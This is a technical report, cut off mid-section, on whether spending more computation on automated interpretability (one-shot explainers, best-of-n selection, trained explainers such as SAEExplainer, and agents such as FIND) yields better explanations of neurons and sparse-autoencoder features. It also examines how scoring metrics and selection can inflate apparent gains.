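# Does spending more computation at analysis time give better interpretability explanations?

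## What is being explained, how it is scored and where computation can be spent

Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a trained neural network do. A large language model has hundreds of thousands of these parts, or millions on some ways of dividing it, and since 2023 researchers have used other language models for much of the labelling. In the usual method, a model reads texts that activate a part once and writes a short description, such as "names of months". Newer systems, called explanation agents, use far more computation on each part. They draft several explanations, write test sentences, run those sentences through the network and revise the explanations based on the results. The question is whether this extra computation makes explanations more accurate, and whether a simpler method given the same amount would have done as well. Analysis-time computation means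 the model calls, tokens and experiments used to explain a network after its training is over. Computation used to train the network, or to train a specialised model to explain it, is counted separately.

### Neurons, features, heads and circuits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In GPT-style models, each token passes through a stack of blocks, each made up of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). A neuron is one unit of an MLP layer. It outputs one number for every token, called its activation, and a high activation means the neuron responds to something at that point in the text. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model on which much of this work began, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in total.

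One example is the "don't stop" neuron, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, credit their OpenAI colleague Leo Gao with discovering. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the neuron activates at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that covers every "stop" still gets a high score. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used a slightly different version as an example, in which a feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The worked example later in this report uses EleutherAI's version.

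Most neurons are messier. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated patterns, and no short description fits it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most common remedy. An SAE is a separate network that takes the vector $x$ of a model's activity at one layer and rewrites it as a much longer vector $f$ in which nearly every entry is zero. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, a paper on an explanation agent of that name, write it as

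$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1,$$

where the squared difference keeps the reconstruction close to the original, the sum of the activations pushes most entries of $f$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each entry of $f$ is a feature. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with SAEs of 16,000 to 262,000 features for a single layer, with a few dozen active on a typical token. Features tend to be cleaner than neurons, though Han and colleagues point out that many are still polysemantic.

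Attention heads need another kind of explanation. A head sets how much each earlier token contributes to the current one and moves information from those tokens to it, so the explanation has to cover what information is moved and from where. For example, induction heads match the current text to an earlier stretch and copy what came next.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one task. EleutherAI ran its explanation pipeline over a published circuit of SAE features from Pythia, a small open model, for a task involving gender bias in short biographies. Features early in the circuit responded to pronouns and gendered names, a pattern that is easy to see from the texts. A feature near the end activated on commas, prepositions and other function words with nothing in common, and the explainer, a Llama model, found no pattern in them. It found the pattern only when it was also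 given the next words that the feature made more likely, which were "her", "she" and "herself".

A component has an input side (what activates it) and an output side (how it affects the model's answer), and the two can differ a lot. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at features for which their agent had reliable descriptions of both sides. The two descriptions were not equivalent in meaning for 70.7% of these features.

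Researchers test the output side by intervening on the component. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy the component's output from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. If a head carries the name of the person a sentence is about, swapping in its output from a sentence about Mary should push the answer towards Mary. Setting the output to zero or to its average is a cruder alternative, because those values may never occur in normal use. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested Bills and colleagues' explanations of GPT-2 neurons on both the input and output sides. They checked whether each neuron activates on all and only the texts its explanation picks out, and whether it causally carries the concept, and found high error rates.

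### The one-shot pipeline

Those GPT-2 explanations came from the method that later work has mostly copied or reacted against. It has four steps.

1. Run a large body of text through the model and record the neuron's activation on every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, give the figure as 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from the model's training data.
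2. Take the excerpts with the highest single-token activations, five of them in Lee and colleagues' account, and show them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens with their activations. GPT-4, the explainer, writes a short description.
3. Give the description, and nothing else about the neuron, to a second model. This scorer predicts the activation on each token of excerpts that the explainer has not seen, on a scale from 0 to 10. The prediction can be an average over the scorer's own uncertainty: 70% on 0 and 30% on 10 makes 3.
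4. Correlate the predicted activations with the real ones.

(Accounts of the numbers vary. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, have 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.)

The choice of excerpts in step 3 affects the score. Neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain no activations. The usual fix is to mix strongly activating excerpts with random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) extended the method to SAE features and scored each feature on five top-activating excerpts and five random ones, 640 tokens in total. Scores were significantly lower with random excerpts only. Neither score is quite right, because the mixture makes activations easier to spot and a small random sample probably understates the quality of a good explanation.

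Correlation is itself a cheaper stand-in. Bills and colleagues' gold standard was to put the predicted activations back into the network and see whether it still behaves normally:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's next-token predictions on text $x$, $s(x)$ the simulated activations of neuron $n$, $\mu$ the neuron's mean activation, and AvgJSD a distance between predictions, averaged over tokens. An explanation scores 1 if replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones leaves the predictions unchanged, and 0 if it changes them as much as replacing the activations with $\mu$ does. This score takes a lot of computation, so the team mostly used the correlation between simulated and real activations.

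In its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI counted just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, about one in 300, and said that the vast majority of the explanations score poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, even on the mixture of top and random excerpts. OpenAI could raise scores by having GPT-4 think up counterexamples and revise the explanations, an early form of what agents now do at length.

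### Delphi: the same idea for millions of features

Paulo and colleagues present Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source library, which applies the pipeline to SAEs. Delphi runs the model over 10 million tokens of public web text and stores the activations of every feature. For each feature, it then selects 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marks the activating tokens, includes their activation strengths, and prompts Llama 3.1 70B to write one concise description. A scorer gets the description and a new set of excerpts.

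Bills and colleagues used the strongest excerpts, while Delphi samples from the whole range of activation strengths. The broad sample did slightly better on average, but the difference can be large for individual features. For one feature, the strongest excerpts led to an explanation about buffers, things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the whole range also brought in "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the share of texts that the scorer sorted correctly rose from 0.74 to 0.93. But a feature for food and leftovers got a clear explanation from its strongest excerpts (0.89) and a vague one about prepositions and articles from the broad sample (0.54).

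Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing explanations in this way costs $20 per 100,000 features. Scoring the same number with their cheapest method that uses a language model as judge costs $588 with Llama 70B, about 29 times as much. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) similarly reports costs of $5 for explaining 540 features with GPT-4.1 and $45 for scoring them. Any method that scores its own drafts as it goes will incur the scoring cost many times.

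### Four scores

Predictive accuracy, also called the simulation score, is the correlation from step 4. With $a_i$ the real activation on token $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ the predicted one, and bars for averages,

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}.$$

Detection drops the token-by-token prediction. The scorer reads whole texts and says for each one whether the feature activates. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of correct answers:

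$$\frac{\text{number of texts with } \hat{y}_m = y_m}{M}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of texts, $y_m$ is 1 if the feature activates in text $m$ and 0 if it does not, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the scorer's answer, coded the same way. Plain accuracy is misleading when there are more texts of one kind than the other. EleutherAI tested with 50 activating texts and 20 non-activating ones, so a scorer that always answers "active" would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on activating texts and the accuracy on non-activating texts, which gives that scorer 50%.

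Fuzzing also counts correct answers, but tokens in each text are marked and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right place. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, a random explanation scores about 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing, so 0.5 is the baseline.

Generative accuracy reverses the direction. A model writes new texts from the explanation alone, and the score is the share that activate the feature. Han and colleagues count a text as a success when its activation $a(t_n)$ exceeds half of the feature's highest recorded activation:

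$$\frac{\text{number of new texts with } a(t_n) > 0.5\, a_{\max}}{N}.$$

An invented example shows how these scores can differ. The feature outputs 10 on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" and 0 on everything else. The example uses ten texts of five words, with each word counted as one token. One explanation, "the word 'stop'", is too broad, and the other, "'stop' after 'don't'", is too narrow. The scorer applies each explanation literally. The last three columns give the activation on "stop", or 0 where the word does not occur.

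| | Text | Real | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Please don't stop the music | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | They don't stop for lunch | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | We don't stop at weekends | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | The rain won't stop today | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | She won't stop talking now | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | The bus stop is closed | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | Stop the car right here | 0 | 10 | 0 |
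| 8 | We came to a stop | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | I don't know his name | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | The cat slept all day | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On detection, the broad explanation gets seven texts right and the narrow one gets eight. Predictive accuracy is computed over all 50 tokens. The broad explanation has five hits, three false alarms and 42 correct zeros, so it scores $5 \times 42 / \sqrt{8 \times 42 \times 5 \times 45} \approx 0.76$. The narrow one has three hits, two misses and 45 correct zeros, and also scores 0.76. For fuzzing, suppose "stop" is marked in texts 1 to 5 and an arbitrary other word is marked in the rest ("bus", "car", "came", "know", "cat"). The broad explanation sorts all ten correctly, because no wrong mark falls on a "stop", while the narrow one rejects the correct marks in texts 4 and 5. For generative accuracy, suppose that a model given only "the word 'stop'" writes ten sentences,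 two of which contain "don't stop" or "won't stop", and that it succeeds every time when given "'stop' after 'don't'".

| Score | Too broad | Too narrow | Too broad, if unrelated sentences replace texts 6–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Detection | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Fuzzing | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Generative accuracy | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The last column is the worrying one because it is close to normal practice. Paulo and colleagues note that most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of text, so random non-activating texts will hardly ever contain the one word that would expose a broad explanation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* says the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. Generative accuracy detects the broad explanation's error but gives the narrow explanation full marks, even though it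 leaves out "won't". An agent that keeps narrowing its explanations could therefore score much higher on generative accuracy while describing less and less of what the feature does.

A low generative score can also result from the feature rather than the explanation. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examined TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of features active at a time, and found features that look interpretable on their top examples but fail to activate on rewrites with the same meaning. These failures were concentrated in rare features. Even a correct explanation of such a feature will produce texts that don't activate it.

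Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well explanations fitted individual texts. The automated scores agreed fairly well with these ratings but were far from interchangeable with them, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### Ways to spend more on one component

Beyond a single cheap pass there are roughly five places for extra computation to go, and most systems combine several.

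- A stronger explainer. The prompt stays the same and a larger model answers it, at a higher price per token.
- More examples. The prompt gets longer. Finding the examples takes a scan of a large corpus, but one scan serves every feature in the SAE, so it costs little per feature for someone who explains all of them and a great deal for someone who wants only three. Liu and colleagues built their agent to avoid the full scan by probing the feature with short token sequences on demand.
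- Longer reasoning. The explainer lists the activating words, looks for what they share and writes out intermediate thoughts before it answers.
- More candidate explanations. The explainer writes ten, a scorer rates them all, and the best one survives. At the $5 to $45 split above, nine tenths of the added money would go on the rating.
- Experiments chosen in the light of earlier results. The system writes a text to test its current guess, measures the real activation, and decides what to try next.

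Only experiments produce evidence that nobody had already collected. Suppose an agent's current explanation is "'stop' after 'don't'". If it tries "the rain won't stop" and sees an unexpected activation, it can widen the explanation. If its explanation is instead "the word 'stop'", it can try "the bus stop is closed", see no activation, and narrow the explanation. A random sample might need thousands of texts to reveal the same two facts. This is the best reason to expect agents to do better, but the advantage depends on the agent thinking of the right sentence to test.

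Computation also grows fastest when the agent runs experiments. Each turn requires a call to the language model that drives the agent and a run of the network under study, and in a simple design the agent rereads its whole history every time. If each turn adds $t$ tokens, the agent reads $tT(T+1)/2$ tokens over $T$ turns. For twenty turns that is 210$t$ tokens, compared with 20$t$ for twenty separate calls of $t$ tokens each. Caching reduces the computation, but it still grows with the square of the number of turns.

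### What a fair comparison needs

An agent differs from a one-shot explainer in both method and budget, so if the agent does better, either could be the reason. A compute-matched baseline separates the two by giving the simpler method the same budget, for example by letting it write and score new one-shot explanations until it has used as many tokens as the agent. Few papers include this baseline by default. Han and colleagues compared SAGE with the one-shot explanations of Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. To make the comparison fair, they listed the same example texts, explainer model, activation measurement and test sets as controls, but not equal computation.

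The baseline should also use a good prompt, because an agent might beat a poor one only because of the prompt's flaws. Longer prompts do not necessarily produce better explanations. Lee and colleagues replaced Bills and colleagues' long list of tokens and activations with the plain excerpt and a list of the most strongly activating words. The average prompt fell from 2,338 tokens to 959, and with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average simulation score rose from 0.17 to 0.21. With GPT-4, the differences between prompts were not statistically significant.

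Final scores must come from texts that were not used in the search for explanations, because choosing the highest-rated candidate inflates its score. Suppose a method rates ten candidate explanations on 100 texts each and keeps the winner, and all ten have a true detection accuracy of 0.75. The standard error of one rating is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 100} \approx 0.043$, and the best of ten independent ratings is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 0.82 despite being no better than the others. The inflation is smaller when candidates are rated on the same texts, because their errors are correlated, but it grows with the number of candidates and so favors the methods that search the most.

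Those texts should also include weak activations and near misses. Explanations written from the strongest excerpts do well on strong excerpts, but in Paulo and colleagues' tests their accuracy fell as activations weakened. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced human evaluations are unreliable because they typically assess only the inputs with the highest activations.

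## Extra computation without experiments: longer reasoning, more samples, trained explainers

The simplest alternative to an agent is a one-shot pipeline that runs no experiments but uses more computation for longer reasoning, more examples, a larger explainer or more candidate explanations. Extra training can also improve the explainer's first attempt. An agent is worth its extra computation only if it beats these options.

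### Longer reasoning, more examples, larger explainers

Most of the direct tests are now old. In 2023, OpenAI reported that more capable explainers got higher average scores, though even GPT-4 explained neurons worse than people did. Paulo and colleagues ran the most complete set of tests in 2024, on more than 500 features from an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B. They changed one thing at a time and scored each explanation on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts. The table gives median scores; a random explanation gets 0.51.

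| Explainer and prompt | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: Llama 3.1 70B, 40 examples | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Standard plus chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 20 examples | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Strongest examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as explainer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Human explainer (100 features) | 0.75 | 0.74 |

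Using less computation than the standard setting lowers scores, and using more barely changes them. Using the small Llama model lowers scores by 0.04 to 0.06, and cutting the examples to ten lowers them by 0.03. Scores vary far more between features, with the middle half ranging from 0.67 to 0.86 on fuzzing under the standard setting. Replacing SAE features with the 32 most active neurons lowers the median to 0.62.

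Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model for longer written reasoning, slowed Paulo and colleagues' pipeline considerably for no gain. In earlier tests (July 2024), EleutherAI found that it led the explainer to "overthink", pick up irrelevant details and write vague explanations. A worked example in Paulo and colleagues' prompt may encourage this. In the example, the model correctly identifies the marked words as common idioms ("over the moon"), then looks for anything it has missed and adds that the texts are positive in tone. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) got lower scores with chain of thought in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, and suspect that it made the explainer's attempts too similar to one another.

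EleutherAI thought that the size and compression of its Llama model might be to blame. None of these tests used a model trained to reason at length. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used one, Qwen3-14B, and mentions an impression that reasoning improved the labels, but gives no measurements. We therefore don't know whether longer reasoning helps a current model.

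In 2024, a larger explainer looked like poor value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored one point higher than Llama on detection and one point lower on fuzzing, while EleutherAI put the cost of running its pipeline over 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $8,500 with Claude and $1,300 with Llama. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains on smaller models. It compared Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini, with Neuronpedia labels written by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On four layers of two smaller models, the two stronger explainers raised generative accuracy by 18 to 22 points over GPT-4o-mini. On two layers of Gemma-2-27B, the change ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7.

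The choice of score probably accounts for much of the disagreement. A broad explanation can score well on detection when the non-activating texts are random, but generative accuracy penalises it. One example feature from He and colleagues responds to code in the Dart programming language, and its default label is "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". That label would do well on detection, because random web text contains little code. But a sentence about HTML, written to match the label, did not activate the feature at all.

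### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection means rating n candidate explanations and keeping the best. Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce used it to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These neurons can output positive or negative numbers, so each got two descriptions, one for positive outputs and one for negative outputs.

For each direction, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 descriptions, each from a different random selection of 10 to 20 strongly activating texts. A scorer then used each description to predict activations on 25 other texts, 20 of them strongly activating and 5 random. Descriptions of the same direction could differ greatly. For example, one neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB". Of five sampled descriptions, the one that listed these fragments scored 0.86. The other four, such as "specific terms related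 to technical information or official documentation", scored between 0.01 and 0.28, so a pipeline that generated only one description would have had a one in five chance of getting the right answer.

The average score of the best description rises quickly over the first few samples and then flattens. Choi and colleagues fitted a power law with a ceiling to the results for up to 25 samples, and it correctly predicted the scores for 26 to 50. Variety among the samples seems to help. Prompts with one worked example did better than prompts with several, possibly because the extra examples made the descriptions more alike.

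The team also compared the method with a human expert, one of the authors, on 100 neurons. The expert, who could revise after seeing the scorer's ratings, wrote about three descriptions per neuron in 3.6 minutes. On texts that neither side had used for selection, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. The scorer may have favored the automated descriptions because it was trained on similar ones, so the team repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama 70B model as scorer. The automated descriptions still averaged higher, at 0.38 compared with the expert's 0.34.

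All this cost about $0.046 per neuron. Scoring accounted for only a quarter of that, compared with nine tenths in some one-shot pipelines, because the team had fine-tuned a small 8B model to do it. The explainer's input was about 110,000 tokens per neuron, or 2,200 per description. Many agents use that much input for one component, so best-of-n is the obvious baseline for them.

### How selection inflates scores

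The earlier example of ten equally good explanations, one of which wins by luck, extends to any number n. If each rating contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's rating is on average $m_n\sigma$ too high, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. With noise of 5 points:

| Explanations | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
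|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_n$ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 |
| Inflation in points | 0 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 11.2 |

A method that samples twenty explanations would therefore appear to gain 9.3 points even if selection improved nothing. That is more than any difference in fuzzing or detection scores between the explainers and prompts in the table of Paulo and colleagues' results.

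In practice the explanations also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the winner's rating exceeds the average by

$$m_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}, \quad \text{of which a share } \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2} \text{ is real.}$$

With five explanations and $\tau = \sigma = 5$, the apparent gain is 8.2 points, of which 4.1 are inflation. Raising $\tau$ to 20 increases the apparent gain to 24 points, of which only 1.4 are inflation. Selection therefore helps most, and inflates the apparent gain least, when the explainer's attempts vary a lot.

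Rescoring the winner on fresh texts removes the inflation and adds only one rating to the n that the search has already used. Choi and colleagues did this for 100 neurons and found that the scores of their best-of-25 descriptions fell by only 0.04 on average. However, they plotted the gain from more samples using the same texts they had used to pick the winners, so part of the rise is inflation. The same problem occurs when an agent tries several hypotheses and reports the score of the best one.

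The amount of noise depends on the score and on the texts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, using about 250 features from each of two models. With a new random draw of activating texts, the share was about zero for simulation and no more than 0.18 for detection, so a high simulation score on one draw did not predict a high score on the next. When they kept the same texts and only reworded the explanations, the share was at least 0.82 for both scores. Candidate explanations should therefore be scored on the same texts. Fuzzing is a poor score for choosing between them because its share was below 0.3 even for rewordings, and the top explanation could simply be the one whose wording happened to score well.

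Fresh texts don't correct a bias in the scorer. If the scorer gives higher scores to a certain kind of explanation, selection will favor that kind, which will score well on fresh texts too. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested Choi and colleagues' descriptions on other measures. One of them, purity, is high when only texts that fit the description activate the neuron strongly. For the tenth of neurons with the highest simulation scores, the descriptions had lower purity than average and were only marginally better for generating texts that activate the neuron. *FADE*'s own one-shot descriptions had much higher purity, but they had an advantage because the team had used its measures to improve its prompts.

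### SAEExplainer: paying in advance

Researchers can also train an explainer on the best samples. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. The fine-tuned model needed 50 samples to reach a score that the original model reached with 150.

He and colleagues' SAEExplainer takes this further and needs only one attempt per feature. It also needs no example texts. The explainer is a chat version of the model under study, and it receives the feature as a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the system adds the feature's vector $v$ to the explainer's own activity $h$ at that position, scaled to the same length:

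$$h' = h + \frac{\|h\|}{\|v\|}\,v.$$

The injection method comes from *Activation Oracles* (2025), which trains a language model to answer questions about activations. An untrained model can't reliably describe such a vector, so He and colleagues train it in five steps. The numbers here are for Gemma-2-9B.

1. Fine-tune the explainer on 10,000 features with their default Neuronpedia labels.
2. Take 5,000 other features and have the explainer write six explanations of each. A second language model writes four texts from each explanation, and the explanation's score is the highest activation that any of the four produces.
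3. Pair the best explanation with a near miss, the highest-scoring one that is at least 15% worse. Drop features for which no explanation works or all six score about the same.
4. Train the explainer to prefer the better explanation in each pair, with a method called direct preference optimization.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the improved explainer, usually on the same 5,000 features.

Step 2 is best-of-six selection using real experiments, with 24 texts per feature. Unlike with an agent, all the experiments happen during training, on features other than those a user will later ask about.

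The first step copies one-shot labels, including their mistakes. He and colleagues rely on the preference rounds to correct the labels, while other projects filter them. In preliminary experiments, *Activation Oracles* used only feature explanations with a detection score above 80%. The later *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether the texts that activate a feature share one clear meaning.

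They tested the result on 300 unseen features per layer. These are the generative accuracies in per cent:

| Model and layer | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 31 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 25 | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, 10 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
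| Gemma-2-27B, 22 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

Explainers with 8 to 27 billion parameters beat the strongest rival by 2.7 to 9.3 points and roughly double the score of the default labels on several layers. The smaller leads are less certain. He et al. ran significance tests only on layer 15 of Llama, where they report a lead over GPT-5 of 5.9 points (95% interval 2.2 to 9.7), although the lead is 3.9 points in their main comparison. They did not test the 2.7-point lead over Claude.

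A bigger concern is that the test closely resembles the training. Step 2 rewards explanations that a model can use to write texts that activate the feature, and generative accuracy measures the same thing with a different prompt. One Llama feature shows the risk. After the first step, its explanation was about naval ships and their specifications, and scored 0. After both preference rounds, it was about the building and commissioning of ships, particularly Royal Navy ships, including their cancellation and fate, and scored a perfect 1. The feature may be that specific, but if it also responds to other navies, neither the reward nor the test would reveal it.

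Two other tests are more independent. For the output score, a judge sees three sets of texts and picks the one that fits the explanation. The model wrote one of these sets while the researchers amplified the feature. SAEExplainer came first on five of the six layers, by 1.3 to 8.3 points. In the human test, three people used the explanations of 50 features to decide which of two texts activates each feature. They averaged 43.7 correct answers with SAEExplainer, 40.7 with Claude, 37.3 with GPT-5 and 31.0 with the default labels. Guessing would give 25. The human test uses real activating texts, so explanations that are too narrow should score lower. The improvement therefore looks real, though smaller than the gain in generative accuracy.

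Selecting from more candidates had a drawback here too. As He and colleagues raised the number per feature from two to six and then ten, generative accuracy kept rising but the output score kept falling. They concluded that optimising for the highest activation narrows the explanations, and settled on six candidates.

Training for one layer of an 8B or 9B model takes roughly nine to eleven hours on a single A100 GPU, mostly to build the preference pairs. Ten hours is 2.2 seconds for each of the 16,384 features in the smallest SAE. At the $1.79 per GPU hour that Choi and colleagues paid, ten hours costs about $18, which would buy best-of-25 descriptions for about 390 neurons. The real break-even point is higher than 390 neurons because the two preference rounds also require up to 240,000 generated texts.

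However, training used 15,000 of those 16,384 features, which leaves fewer than 1,400 new ones to explain. The explainer could also relabel the features it trained on, but He and colleagues tested only unseen ones, so the quality of those labels is unknown. The largest SAE leaves far more features to explain, since training on layer 22 used 30,000 of 131,072. He and colleagues have also not shown that an explainer can work on a model with a different internal width, so each new model needs its own. Training an explainer makes sense for someone who wants to understand every feature in a large SAE. If they only want to explain three suspicious features in a new model, training takes more than three GPU hours per feature, and best-of-n or an agent is likely to need less compute.

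## The first explanation agents: counterexample revision, FIND and MAIA

Longer reasoning and best-of-n selection both work from existing evidence. The first methods to collect new evidence for each component appeared in 2023, and the earliest was an extra step in OpenAI's one-shot pipeline.

### Revising explanations with counterexamples

The one-shot pipeline gives GPT-4 a neuron's strongest excerpts but not the texts on which its explanation would fail. OpenAI added a revision step to find such texts. GPT-4 proposes possible counterexamples to its first explanation, the team measures the neuron's real activations on them, and GPT-4 revises the explanation using the results. For the "don't stop" neuron, "the bus stop is closed" would be a useful counterexample.

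OpenAI's summary reports that counterexample revision raised scores, but gives neither the size of the gain nor a control. The control matters because revision gives GPT-4 a second attempt and a second batch of texts, and either might raise scores even if the texts were ordinary excerpts. A fair test would compare revision using counterexamples with revision using the same number of ordinary excerpts.

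Revision also depends on the explainer producing the right counterexample. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) reduce this dependence for SAE features, whose explanations they found too broad. They use a similarity measure to find "close negatives", sentences that are near misses for the feature. They also split each explanation into components, to allow for features with several meanings.

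### FIND: functions with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so a higher score doesn't prove that an explanation is right. OpenAI's team had written a few "neuron puzzles" with known answers, 19 in all. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built a much larger test of this kind, with 2,275 functions:

- 1,000 functions on numbers, such as a straight line or a sine wave. Some have added noise, and some return random values on part of their range.
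- 1,000 functions on strings, such as reversing a word. Most combine two operations.
- 200 "entity" functions, which imitate neurons. Each takes a word and returns a number near 1 if the word relates to a hidden concept, such as chess or Greek mythology. Sixty of them respond to either of two concepts, like a polysemantic neuron.
- 75 "relation" functions, which map one thing to another, such as a gemstone to its color. Fifty of them have an exception built in.

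A language model, Vicuna-13B, computes the entity and relation functions. The agent can't see how any function works. It can only choose inputs and read the outputs repeatedly, then write a description.

In one published run, the hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4 started with "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" returned a high value (0.98). Its next batch included "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (0.001). It then tried "bus" (0.98), "train" (0.13) and "boat" (0.0004), and finished with "motorcycle" (0.95), "scooter" (0.54) and three vehicles that don't use roads, all near zero. It answered "ground transportation vehicles". Its tests were sensible, but it did not use the low value for "train", which distinguishes road transport from ground transport.

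### A capital city that is sometimes undefined

Another function returns the capital of a country, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. An agent that tries Japan and Mexico gets Tokyo and Mexico City, so the function seems to return capitals. If the agent then tries Peru, it gets "undefined". The function might lack an entry for Peru, or it might fail on Spanish-speaking countries, though the result for Mexico is evidence against that. Trying Brazil, Argentina and Spain would show that the exception is South America.

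The agent almost always missed the exception in functions like this one and described them much as it described the versions without an exception. Schwettmann and colleagues suspect that it tried too few inputs. GPT-4 averaged only 4.1 rounds of tests per function, although it could try several inputs in each round. South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so ten countries picked at random would include none of them about half the time.

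The scoring hardly penalises this mistake. A second model reads the description and picks which of three input-output pairs fits it, where the other two pairs come from different functions. Random guessing would score 0.33. Each function gets ten such tests, and only two of the tests for the capitals function involve South America. "Maps countries to capitals" should therefore pass the other eight. It may also pass those two, because "Peru: undefined" fits a function about countries better than "ruby: red" does. Relation functions with exceptions scored slightly higher than those without.

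### How often the agents succeeded

Schwettmann and colleagues compared three set-ups on the entity and relation functions. In the first, the model ran no experiments and wrote a description from ten given inputs and their outputs. Two of the inputs were relevant to the function and eight were distractors. In the second, the agent chose all its own inputs. In the third, it started from the ten given inputs and then ran its own tests.

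| | Given examples only | Agent | Agent starting from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Entities, GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Entities, Llama-2-70B | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Relations, GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Relations, GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Relations, Llama-2-70B | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

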